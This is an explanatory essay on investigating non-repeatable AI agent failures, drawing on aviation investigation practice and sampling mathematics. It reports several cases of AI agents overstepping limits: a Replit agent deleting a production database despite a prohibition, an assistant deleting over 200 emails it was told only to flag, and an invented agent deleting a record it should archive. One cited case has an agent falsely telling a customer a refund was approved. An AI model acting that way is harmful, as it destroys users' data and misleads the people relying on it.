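# Investigating AI failures that do not recur

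## How aviation reconstructs failures and how a language model produces its output

Incident analysis means finding out how a failure happened so that people can prevent it from happening again. An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Civil aviation is the best-known model for this work. Its accident investigators reconstruct crashes from recordings, wreckage and interviews. Its confidential reporting schemes collect accounts of mistakes and close calls from the people who were there, and analysts phone some of them with follow-up questions.

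Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many automated assistants, are harder to investigate that way because software chooses their output partly at random. The same request can go well a thousand times and badly once, and when an investigator sends it again to observe the failure, the failure usually doesn't recur. People disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Much of the disagreement is about what aviation investigators do in practice and where exactly randomness enters a language model's output.

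### What an accident investigation works from and what it delivers

International rules for accident investigation date from April 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international flight. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) is the thirteenth edition. The state where an accident happens must open an investigation, though it may delegate the work, and the investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator. The investigation's sole objective is prevention, and states must keep it separate from proceedings on blame or liability.

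A flight data recorder logs quantities such as altitude, airspeed and control positions throughout the flight, and a cockpit voice recorder captures what the crew said and the sounds around them. Investigators must have the recorders read out without delay, and must also use ground recordings, such as radar data and radio traffic with air traffic control. Where feasible, they visit the scene, examine the wreckage and take statements from witnesses. A pathologist examines the bodies of crew members who died. Away from the scene, specialists take components apart and run tests and simulations.

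Each of these sources can fill gaps left by the others. A recorder might show that an engine lost thrust at a particular second, but it will not show why a bearing inside the engine cracked. To find that out, investigators need the bearing, a microscope and perhaps an identical part to load until it breaks. Physical evidence also lasts, so several laboratories can examine the same bearing in turn. ICAO therefore obliges the state to keep the wreckage safe for as long as the investigation needs it, and to photograph or otherwise preserve any evidence that might disappear. In March 2026 its council approved an amendment that, according to ICAO, makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028.

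An investigation ends with a final report, which the state should publish within twelve months if it can. ICAO prescribes four parts for the report. The factual part begins with a history of the flight, which narrates the events leading to the accident and reconstructs the flight path where that helps. It then covers the aircraft, the crew, the weather, the recorders, the wreckage and any tests. The analysis may use only information documented in the factual part, so a reader can trace any conclusion back to the evidence for it. The conclusions list findings together with causes, contributing factors or both, and should include "deeper systemic" causes as well as immediate ones. The last part contains the recommendations.

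ICAO's distinction between a cause and a contributing factor matters for systems with randomness in them. A cause is an action, omission, event or condition, or some combination of these, that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences milder. Investigators can therefore name a contributing factor without showing that the accident could not have happened without it. This is a weaker test than the one for a root cause, commonly understood as the earliest factor in a causal chain whose removal would have prevented the failure. ICAO also asks investigators to determine causes only "if possible", and some investigations have closed without anyone reproducing the suspected fault.

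At any stage of an investigation, investigators must recommend any preventive action they think is urgent. A state that receives a recommendation has ninety days to tell the investigating state what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing. It must then monitor the progress of any action it takes. If significant new evidence turns up after the investigation has closed, the investigating state must reopen it.

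### The path of a report through NASA's reporting system

An investigation on this scale starts only after an accident or a serious incident. Most mistakes in the air lead to neither, but failing to share their lessons can lead to deaths. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*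 (2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned to NASA to build a reporting system because NASA had no part in enforcement or investigation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on 15 April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all file reports, online or by post, and some airlines forward reports their staff have filed with the company. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, has no violation on record from the previous five years, and was not involved in a crime or an accident.

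Two analysts screen each new report within five working days. The analysts have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics. They first pick out reports that need urgent handling and reports that don't belong in a confidential scheme. Under FAA rules, NASA passes information about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and information about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's identity still attached. When several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They then choose which reports to analyze more fully and code those using the system's own taxonomy.

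At this stage an analyst may telephone the person who filed the report to ask follow-up questions, which is known as a callback. NASA runs a sister scheme for railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. Its leaflet for railway workers explains that an analyst may call because a report lacks information or to understand the safety issue better, and asks them to ring back within three days. Whatever the reporter adds goes into the analysis and the final record. If a pilot writes that the crew set the wrong altitude, for example, the analyst can ask what the display showed at that moment, who was talking, and what the pilot had expected the controller to say. A callback depends on someone who was present, who remembers, and who can answer questions that didn't occur to them while filling in the form.

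Analysts can question the reporter only before they remove every detail that could identify that person directly or indirectly. NASA sends the top of the form, an identification strip with the reporter's name and address, back to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report. The remaining record carries an accession number that nobody can trace back to the person, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the US government's budget office.

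Some reports also lead to an alert, and analysts may identify the need for one at any point from screening to callback (NASA, 2013). NASA issues alert bulletins for time-critical hazards and "For Your Information" notices for less urgent ones. Both omit identifying details and go to an organisation with the power to act. NASA has no authority to correct anything itself. In 2023 it sent Los Angeles airport a notice about taxiway markings. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge and repaint the "X" on the closed pavement and move it nearer the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for an active one.

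ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 for every working day. In an April 2026 newsletter, NASA put the usual intake above 10,000 a month and the total since 1976 above 2.3 million, although it counted 8,846 reports for February 2026. Airlines now forward most reports to NASA. In 2025 NASA planned for up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85 percent) and people filing 18,660 directly online and 240 on paper. ASRS issued 7,436 alerts from its start to the end of 2023, or roughly one for every 278 reports.

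NASA doesn't verify the reports, as it acknowledges in the introduction to *ASRS Database Online*, but it passes them to authorities who can investigate. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. NASA receives several thousand reports of altitude deviations each year, and it acknowledges that these could be more than half of all deviations or a small fraction of them. ASRS is good at identifying hazards and explaining them in the words of the people involved, but data on how often they occur has to come from another source.

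### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To write the next token, it takes all the text so far and runs it through a very large calculation whose result depends on the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The calculation yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

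p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is the probability of choosing it. The sum in the denominator runs over every token j in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end.

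The effect of temperature is easiest to see by comparing two tokens, a and b. Dividing one probability by the other makes the denominators cancel, which leaves

p_a / p_b = exp((z_a − z_b) / T)

If the odds of token a against token b are R to 1 at temperature 1, they are R^(1/T) to 1 at temperature T. Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. As T approaches zero, the odds in favour of the top-scoring token grow without limit. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token every time.

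An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. To use a tool, the model writes a request token by token, as it writes everything else, in a format that the surrounding program recognises. The program carries out the request and pastes the result, such as a web page, an error message or a database entry, into the text. The model then continues from there. The transcript of a run is the record of its inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool calls, and even a small task can involve thousands of tokens.

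Each draw becomes part of the text on which every later probability depends, so one unlikely word near the beginning can change what is likely for the rest of the run. Whole transcripts also almost never repeat. If each token in a 2,000-token run had, on average, a 99 percent chance of being chosen, the chance of getting the identical sequence again would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. But many different transcripts can end in the same action. An agent may word its notes differently every time and still do the right thing every time, or nearly every time.

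### An invented example

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A company's support agent can read tickets and look up, archive and delete customer records. The agent receives a ticket to archive a customer's record but deletes the record instead.

The failure needs two steps. First, the agent misreads the ticket, which happens in 1 run of 50. In these runs, the reasoning it writes before acting (its chain of thought) begins by describing the request as one to remove the record. The original ticket is still in the text, and in 39 of every 40 runs with a misreading the agent recovers and archives the record. In the remaining run it takes the second step and calls the deletion tool. If it never deletes without first misreading, the failure rate, meaning the share of runs in which the failure occurs under stated conditions, is 1/50 × 1/40, or 1 in 2,000.

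We can apply the formula to the misreading if we treat it as a choice between two tokens, one for the right reading and one for the wrong one. This is a simplification, because a real misreading could spread over several tokens. A chance of 1 in 50 at temperature 1 means odds of 49 to 1 against the misreading. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to 49 squared, or 2,401 to 1, and the agent misreads the ticket in 1 run of 2,402. At temperature 2 they fall to the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, and it misreads the ticket in 1 run of 8.

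The lower temperature applies to every token in the run, including those that lead from the misreading to the deletion, so the 1 in 40 would change too. How much it changes depends on how many token choices go into it and how close each choice is. Multiplying 2,402 by 40 to get a failure rate of 1 in 96,080 at the lower setting would be correct only if the 1 in 40 stayed the same.

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, so it reduces rare errors but increases errors when the wrong token scores highest. Suppose another ticket is worded so confusingly that the agent is more likely to misread it than not, at odds of 3 to 2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 those odds become 9 to 4, and the agent goes wrong in 69 percent of runs instead of 60. At zero it misreads that ticket every time.

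Many operators also use top-p sampling, in which the software keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach a set total probability, and discards the rest before drawing. In the invented case, the correct reading has a probability of 98 percent, so with the total set to 95 percent it would be the only one kept and the misreading could never occur. If the original run had this setting off, an investigator who turned it on to study the deletion would get a correct result every time and learn nothing about the failure.

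### Playback, exact replay and resampling

"Rerunning" a failure can mean several things. Playback means reading a recorded run without running the model again. Exact replay means running the model again so that it produces the recorded output token for token. Resampling means running the model many times from the same starting point to see how often each outcome occurs.

Investigators play back a flight recorder, and an analyst can play back the agent's transcript in the same way. For the deletion, the analyst sees the ticket, the reasoning that misdescribed the request, and the call to the deletion tool, in order. Playback does not require the failure to happen again.

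Exact replay requires much more. The software would need the same weights, settings, text and random draws, and the tools would have to return the same replies as the first time. Calling the tools again won't reproduce those replies, because the record no longer exists and a lookup today returns an error message. Setting the temperature to zero fixes the draws but doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because the model's scores can still differ slightly between runs on the same hardware.

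Resampling measures how often a failure occurs across many new runs instead of reconstructing the original one. It requires a copy of the database as it was before the failure and a chosen starting point. If the runs start from the ticket, 2,000 of them at the original settings would produce one deletion on average, compared with about fifty if they start just after the misreading, with the wrong description already in the text.

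## The view that aviation's method breaks down

Few investigators will rerun a ticket 2,000 times to see one deletion, and some people who respond to AI failures for a living have concluded that the usual way of investigating doesn't work on these systems. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft describes the usual way as replaying what happened, finding the defect and patching it. The company argues that with AI, the same prompt may produce something different tomorrow, and the root cause "is not a line of code; it is a probability distribution".

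That argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a failure may not recur when someone reruns the same input. The second is that its cause lies in training data and weights, which nobody can inspect the way a laboratory inspects a part. The third is that the system contains no discrete fault to repair, so the cause can be traced no further than the model having sampled that output.

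### The failure may not recur

*Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), by two Microsoft engineers, describes an agent that trades shares. A customer asks it to sell $1,000 of stock. The agent puts 1,000 in the quantity field and sells 1,000 shares at $190 each, for a total of $190,000. The broker's software accepts the order as valid, so no alarm goes off. When an engineer sends the same prompt to the same model eleven times, the agent gets it right every time.

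The digital forensics researchers Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, ran into the same problem when they studied what traces OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They gave it a series of tasks on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk made after each one. Although they fixed every variable they could control, the assistant didn't always behave the same way. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a text file instead, so an investigator who had learned from one run where to look could look in the wrong place after another. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same every time, and only what the model itself had written or chosen varied.

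A forensic examiner who holds a copy of a disk can examine it again whenever someone disputes a finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that AI evidence offers no such assurance, because even faithfully preserved evidence may not reproduce the behaviour, and the provider may have updated or retired the model in the meantime. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) treats sampling as the mechanism of a language model, which no setting removes. It argues that language models are unfit for decisions such as how much capital to allocate, because an independent party must be able to reconstruct the answer from the same inputs. The paper also argues for a rival type of model.

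### The cause lies where nobody can inspect it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, researchers "often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output". A model has billions or trillions of weights, and whatever it has learned about archiving and deleting is spread across many of them. Methods for interpreting the weights depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

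*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, similarly says that a complete accident analysis would examine the model's internal processing, but that this is unlikely to be practical soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools for examining it are, and using them requires access that raises trade-secret and security concerns for the companies that build the models.

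Getting access to the evidence is a separate obstacle from the difficulty of reading weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs but no weights, the provider has weights and training data, and the regulator at first has only the outputs. The provider usually holds the evidence that could best explain the failure, and the people harmed often can't get it. ICAO, by contrast, gives accident investigators a right to all the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that even a provider's tools for estimating which training examples influenced an output give indications and don't prove causes by themselves. They still think the cause can be found, because the provider in their scenario traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence.

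### Nothing is broken

A cracked bearing no longer does what its designer specified, but in the support agent's failure every component did what it was built to do. The model gave the correct reading a probability of 98 percent, the software sampled according to the model's probabilities, and the deletion tool deleted the record it was given. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask investigators to keep open, as their null hypothesis, that a faithfully functioning model can produce a harmful output without any attack.

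According to Microsoft's guidance for companies, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, bad behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's situation, and an investigation may narrow down these causes without isolating one defect. Microsoft still tells response teams to investigate, and it keeps most of its established practice, such as putting one person in command and stopping the harm first. Like *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), researchers in systems safety regard failure as a normal behaviour of a complex system, but they take this as a reason to study the whole system.

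### Where "ask why five times" stops

In the five whys method, an investigator looks for a root cause by asking why something happened, then why that happened, and so on for about five rounds until the answer is something an organisation can fix. Suppose an engine loses thrust because a bearing cracked. The bearing cracked because it ran short of oil, and it ran short of oil because a filter in the oil line was blocked. The filter was blocked because nobody had replaced it, and nobody had replaced it because the maintenance schedule left it out. The investigator can check each answer against an object or a document, and the airline can correct the schedule.

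The customer record disappeared because the agent called the deletion tool. The agent called the tool because it had described the ticket as a request to remove the record, and sampling produced that description. The investigator has reached the random draw by the third answer, and from there the question "why?" can mean two things.

Asking why the deletion happened can mean asking why this run drew the wrong reading when 49 runs in 50 don't. The only answer is the random number that the software drew at that moment. A different number would have prevented the deletion, so the draw meets the usual test for a cause, but nobody can do anything with that finding. The question can also mean why the wrong reading had a probability as high as 1 in 50. The answer to that is informative and lies somewhere in the ticket's wording, the instructions and the weights. According to the hidden-cause claim,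 investigators can't find the part that lies in the weights. Better tools for reading weights might one day change this, but they would not make the random draw any more informative.

*The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, applies five whys to a similar case, in which an agent tells a customer that the company has approved a refund when it hasn't. The final answer is that the model's probability distribution allowed that output, which suggests no fix and no task for anyone. Five whys also follows a single line of causes, but the probability of the false approval depended jointly on the prompt, the customer's record, the order in which tools replied and the temperature.

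The blog oversimplifies aviation by describing it as a field in which a defect is simply a defect. ICAO accepts contributing factors that only made an accident more likely, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that aviation inquiries almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. Most people who argue that investigation doesn't work for AI are comparing AI with ordinary software, where the same input usually produces the same bug. Their argument applies best to a software team's report form with one box for the root cause, and less well to an accident investigation.

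### The deletion if all three claims held

Suppose the company reported the deletion to a scheme like NASA's. An analyst calls the employee who noticed that the record was missing. The employee can explain what the ticket asked for and how the loss was discovered, but didn't see the agent misread the ticket and doesn't know why it did. The analyst asks the employee to send the ticket again, and this time the agent archives the record. Even if the employee sent it twenty times, there would be a 99 percent chance that the agent made no mistake. If the analyst asks the agent why it misread the ticket, it will generate an answer, but it has no memory of the run apart from whatever text the analyst supplies. The callback would therefore add only some background and a note that the failure did not recur.

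The investigators would report only that the agent deleted the record after misreading the ticket, and that they could not determine why it misread the ticket. ICAO's rules permit such a finding because they require causes only where possible. But if the three claims held for AI failures in general, every investigation of this kind would end with such a finding.

The recommendation would probably be to reword the agent's instructions so that the agent distinguishes archiving from removing. Adora Nwodo, in LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026), calls "we improved the prompt" "a wish with a commit hash" (the identifier of a saved change to code). Nwodo would ban the phrase from incident reviews unless it comes with a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards. Rerunning the ticket can't serve as that test, because the old instructions pass it 1,999 times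 in 2,000. The company could report that it had followed the recommendation without anyone knowing whether the new wording had made any difference.

The company could also make a person confirm every deletion. A supporter of the no-defect claim would reply that this contains the failure without repairing anything, since the agent would still misread one ticket in fifty. Nwodo recommends containment anyway, arguing that a team can't change a failure rate set in someone else's training run.

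### Why the claims are independent

A failure can recur reliably and remain unexplained. For example, an agent at temperature zero might misread the same ticket every time, even though every human reader finds it clear. An engineer could watch the failure as often as necessary and still not know what about the wording causes the misreading. In this case, the claim that failures do not recur is false, but the claim that their causes are hidden may be true. Chawla and Koul warn teams that temperature zero can produce this kind of repeated error.

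Some failures, by contrast, can be understood from a single occurrence. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues a case in which a user had told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost this instruction when it compacted its context (shortened the text it was working from), and it then deleted more than 200 emails.

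The hidden-cause and no-defect claims can also each be true without the other. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the database that another company's live service depended on, while the user had forbidden changes. According to the report, the deletion happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. The companies could separate development from the live site without knowing anything about the weights. Conversely, suppose researchers showed that the support agent misreads tickets because thousands of training documents use "archive" and "remove" interchangeably. They would know the cause, but each document would contribute so little that there would be no single thing to repair.

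In practice the claims do reinforce each other. A failure that won't recur gives investigators few chances to test an explanation or a fix.

### What would refute each claim

The claim that AI failures do not recur is wrong about a given incident if the failure returns at a measurable rate when someone recreates the conditions. Wang and colleagues recreated the conditions of reported incidents. They rebuilt the Replit case as an offline project in which running the tests wipes 1,206 production records, and asked agents to fix a bug. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. The team also ran 15 selected rebuilds 30 more times each with one model, and every rebuild that had previously led to harm did so again.

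These results show that a kind of failure recurs, but not that the original run would, because the team worked from public reports without the companies' logs. They are also weak evidence about rare failures. Of 108 rebuilds, 51 produced no harm in the main runs, but seeing no harm in 15 sessions only rules out rates above roughly 20 percent. Fewer than one in a hundred tests of that size would reproduce the support agent's deletion. For models that run on an investigator's own computer, exact replay would be a more direct refutation, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports achieving it with a local model that handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed.

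To refute the hidden-cause claim, someone would have to trace the misreading to particular training examples or structures in the weights, change only those, and show that the misreading became rarer while the model otherwise behaved as before. Other investigators would need to reach the same result. Explaining a single event without examining the model's internals would be a smaller achievement. King's College London describes a method that searches the possible causes of one driverless-car crash for the root cause, which failure statistics can't identify. The possible causes it mentions include an object the car saw miles earlier, so the method could identify what set off a failure without explaining why the model reacted as it did. Still, explanations may be lacking partly because the work is new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety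 as nascent.

The no-defect claim is wrong if investigators can prevent the failure by changing one specific thing. For nearly every incident, Wang and colleagues built a control that was identical except that it lacked the reported cause. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the reported cause and in at most 1 percent without it. This is good evidence that failures such as Replit's had a specific defect to repair.

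But the low figure partly follows from the design, because the team required that even a reckless agent do no harm in the control. In the Replit control, an agent can run the tests just as carelessly, but they touch only a temporary database. The experiment therefore shows a fault in the surroundings but not whether the model has one too. A supporter of the no-defect claim can accept the result and still say that nobody has repaired the carelessness. Wang and colleagues also changed the runs themselves. In 208 sessions that had ended in harm, they made a single change at the step where the harm began, which prevented the harm in 118.

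## The view that useful findings do not need a repeatable failure

Adora Nwodo's advice to contain a failure that a team can't repair resembles what systems safety researchers argued long before language models existed. These researchers, who study accidents in fields such as aviation, medicine and heavy industry, hold that a serious accident needs several conditions to come together, so changing any one of them can prevent the next accident. Investigators can then make useful recommendations without reproducing the accident or finding out why one pilot or component behaved as it did.

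### Accidents with several causes

In a 2000 article on human error for the medical journal *BMJ*, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and trained staff each stop some mistakes, but every safeguard has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished slips by people on the spot from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a confusing display, which designers and managers create and may not notice for years. Nobody can predict the next slip, but investigators can look for latent conditions and correct them.

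Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals, went further in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that a complex system always contains several flaws, none of which is enough to cause a catastrophe alone, and that the mix of flaws keeps changing. He therefore thought it a mistake to name one root cause, because each contributor is necessary and only the combination is sufficient. If Cook is right, the five whys method goes wrong in the support agent's case well before it reaches the random draw.

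Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A safe system needs limits on what it may do, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. This can happen even if every component works as its designer intended, so an investigation does not need to find a broken part. For the support agent, one limit would be to delete a record only when a ticket asks for it. Only the model's own reading of the ticket enforced that limit. An investigator can establish this from the agent's permissions and program code without rerunning the agent.

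Suppose the company now makes an employee confirm each deletion, and the employee catches 19 of every 20 wrong ones. The share of tickets that end in a lost record falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40,000, whether the misreading came from the ticket's wording, the training data or chance. The calculation assumes the employee's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. An employee who reads the same badly worded ticket might well make the same mistake, and then the improvement would be smaller.

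### The Boeing 737 rudder

In a few aviation accidents, investigators had wreckage and recordings but could not make the failure recur. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was approaching Colorado Springs when it suddenly rolled right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The flight data recorder logged only five quantities. The hydraulic unit that moves the rudder was too badly damaged by fire for investigators to test as a whole.

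According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999), the board ended its first investigation of the United flight 585 crash in December 1992 without conclusive evidence of a cause. It thought the most likely explanations were a fault in the flight controls or a rotor, a rolling mass of air that high winds can produce near mountains. It nevertheless made seven recommendations. Two asked the FAA to study dangerous winds around Colorado Springs and other mountain airports. Four came after a ground check on another 737 in July 1992 led investigators to discover that the rudder could move in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. The damaged rudder control unit from flight 585 could not have reversed in that way, because its parts fitted together differently.

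The wind study eventually weakened the case that a rotor caused the crash. Scientists who took measurements around Colorado Springs in 1997 found rotors turning at no more than 0.05 radians per second, a twelfth of the rate that would make a 737 extremely hard to control. Winds on the day of the crash had been two to three times stronger, but even a rotor turning three times as fast would have reached only a quarter of the dangerous rate.

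By then a second 737 had crashed. On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 flew through the wake of a Boeing 727 near Pittsburgh, rolled to the left and hit the ground, killing all 132 people on board. All parties to the investigation agreed that the rudder had swung as far left as it could go at that speed, but they disagreed about whether a pilot or a fault in the hydraulic unit had moved it.

This time the unit was in good enough condition to test. Engineers subjected it to loads like those the wake might have caused and added gas to its hydraulic fluid, and it worked normally. They also tried to jam similar valves with chips of metal and other materials. Only one chip, made of hardened steel, jammed a valve, and it left a mark that the valve from flight 427 did not have.

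The unit directs fluid with two metal sleeves that slide back and forth, one inside the other. In 1996 engineers cooled the unit to about −40°C and injected fluid at about 77°C. The outer sleeve stuck, in one run for about five seconds, but the jam left no mark. A new unit worked normally under the same conditions. Boeing's engineers studied the data and found that if the outer sleeve sticks and the pilot pushes hard on a pedal, the linkage can bend and the inner sleeve can slide too far. The fluid then drives the rudder the wrong way, and the pilot can hold it there by continuing to push.

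In flight tests, however, the fluid and the valve were within about 7°C of each other, while the laboratory jams had needed a far larger difference. The NTSB never found out how the sleeve could stick in normal service without leaving evidence.

In June 1996 a third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, yawed and rolled without the crew's command. The crew regained control, and the captain was able to tell investigators that he had "stood pretty hard on the pedal". Boeing and the NTSB each simulated the event, and both simulations matched the recorded headings to within one degree. Boeing assumed that the captain had pressed the right pedal, while the NTSB assumed that he had pressed the left one and the rudder had reversed. The data fitted both accounts because the recorder had stored the heading only once per second.

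The NTSB rejected Boeing's account partly because both pilots remembered the captain pushing hard on the left pedal. The account also required him to react faster than people normally can. On a later test flight, he took 0.6 seconds to respond to a sudden rudder movement, even though he knew it was coming.

In March 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve and a reversed rudder had most likely caused the USAir crash. It had already issued 25 recommendations prompted by the accident, including some on better flight recorders and on recovering from sudden rolls. It then issued ten more, including one for a "reliably redundant" rudder system, meaning one with dependable backup if part of it fails. The FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* records that Boeing rejected the idea of a reversal and that the FAA thought nobody had found a definitive cause. Despite this disagreement about the cause, Boeing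 proposed a redesigned system with two separate hydraulic units, and in 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a new system within six years.

The United crash is also evidence that recommendations alone are not enough. Many experts had told the first investigators that the rudder unit could not jam in a way that reversed the rudder. Boeing later changed the valve to prevent the kind of reversal discovered in 1992, but a second kind remained possible and was discovered only in the temperature tests. USAir 427 crashed 21 months after the NTSB had closed the United case without finding a cause. The NTSB found the mechanism it had missed through a partial reproduction, in conditions that no airliner was expected to meet.

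The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) revised the board's earlier finding and attributed that crash to a rudder reversal too. When it announced the change, the NTSB said the crash had been one of only four accidents to transport-category aircraft, which include airliners, whose cause it had failed to determine in its 34-year history, leaving three. The number is low partly because the NTSB has to name only a probable cause, which can be the mechanism it considers most likely.

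### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units supplying flight data to the aircraft's other systems had begun sending brief false values. Two minutes later the flight control computers responded to false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air by commanding the aircraft to pitch down.

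Investigators tried to make the unit produce the false values again. The work included a flight around a naval radio station near Learmonth to test whether its transmissions could be responsible, Australian Aviation reported at the time. In December 2008 a unit on another Qantas aircraft malfunctioned in the same area. The ATSB identified two other occasions when a unit had behaved similarly without upsetting the aircraft. The ATSB eventually judged the radio station an unlikely cause and attributed the false values to some "rare type of internal or external trigger event", according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. The unit's manufacturer had not anticipated this kind of failure in its safety analysis.

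The investigation took three years and two months and did not find the trigger. The manufacturer still redesigned the algorithm that processed the angle readings, so that similar false values would not push the nose down again. The pitch-down was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so waiting for another would have been impractical.

This strongly supports the systems-safety view, because the remedy did not depend on the missing explanation. The case was also easier than the support agent's in one respect, because the flight control computers followed fixed rules. Although nobody could make the measuring unit misbehave on demand, engineers could work out how the computers had turned its false readings into a dive. In the support agent's run, the model both misread the ticket and called the deletion tool, and sampling affects both steps.

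### How investigators handle a pilot's lapse

Investigators can learn from a pilot's error without repeating it or examining the pilot's brain. They cannot recreate the same fatigue and expectations, so they ask whether the circumstances made the error likely for anyone.

Reason described the substitution test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) and credited it to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone of comparable training and experience who has only the information that person had at the time. If the substitute would probably have acted the same way, blaming the individual is pointless, and the surroundings need fixing instead, such as the procedure, the equipment or the training. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they would have acted the same way.

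The NTSB came close to this test in the two 737 crashes. It found that the crews "could not be expected" to have diagnosed a reversed rudder and worked out how to recover under the circumstances of their flights. That is a judgement about pilots in general, and it led to recommendations on training. The FAA was more critical of the USAir crew, saying that a pilot stalled the aircraft by pulling the control column fully back and keeping it there. But the FAA also said that poor understanding of such upsets was widespread among airline pilots, and in 1998 an industry group released training material on recovering from them. Neither agency needed to explain what an individual pilot was thinking.

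The substitution test is a thought experiment, and an investigator who knows how the flight ended may overestimate what a substitute would have noticed. With a language model, investigators can use the model itself as the substitute and run it thousands of times.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this tradition to agents. They borrow from methods such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels, from an unsafe act in the cockpit up to decisions by the organisation. Their own framework has three categories, and an incident can involve factors from all of them:

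- System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and human feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary program code that connects the model to users and tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include an unclear or contradictory task, a tool that gives the agent more power than it needs, and missing or malicious information.
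- Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that come just before the harm. An agent may overlook something (observation), misinterpret it (understanding), choose a bad course (decision-making) or carry out a good one badly (action execution).

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for mistakes in an agent's output or behaviour, and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind. They attribute these errors to system and contextual factors. The boundaries between categories can be unclear, and the choice of category should depend on which one helps to find a remedy.

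The framework could produce the following candidates when applied to the invented deletion. The details of the instructions, tools and training data are also invented.

| Possible factor | Category | How to check that it was present | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent describes the archive request as a removal | Cognitive error (understanding) | Read the transcript | None directly |
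| The ticket says "clear out this customer" | Contextual (task definition) | Read the ticket | Replace free text with a form |
| The agent can delete records, though its job rarely requires it | Contextual (tools) | Read its permissions | Remove the deletion tool |
| The instructions never define "archive" | System (system prompt) | Read the instructions | Add a definition |
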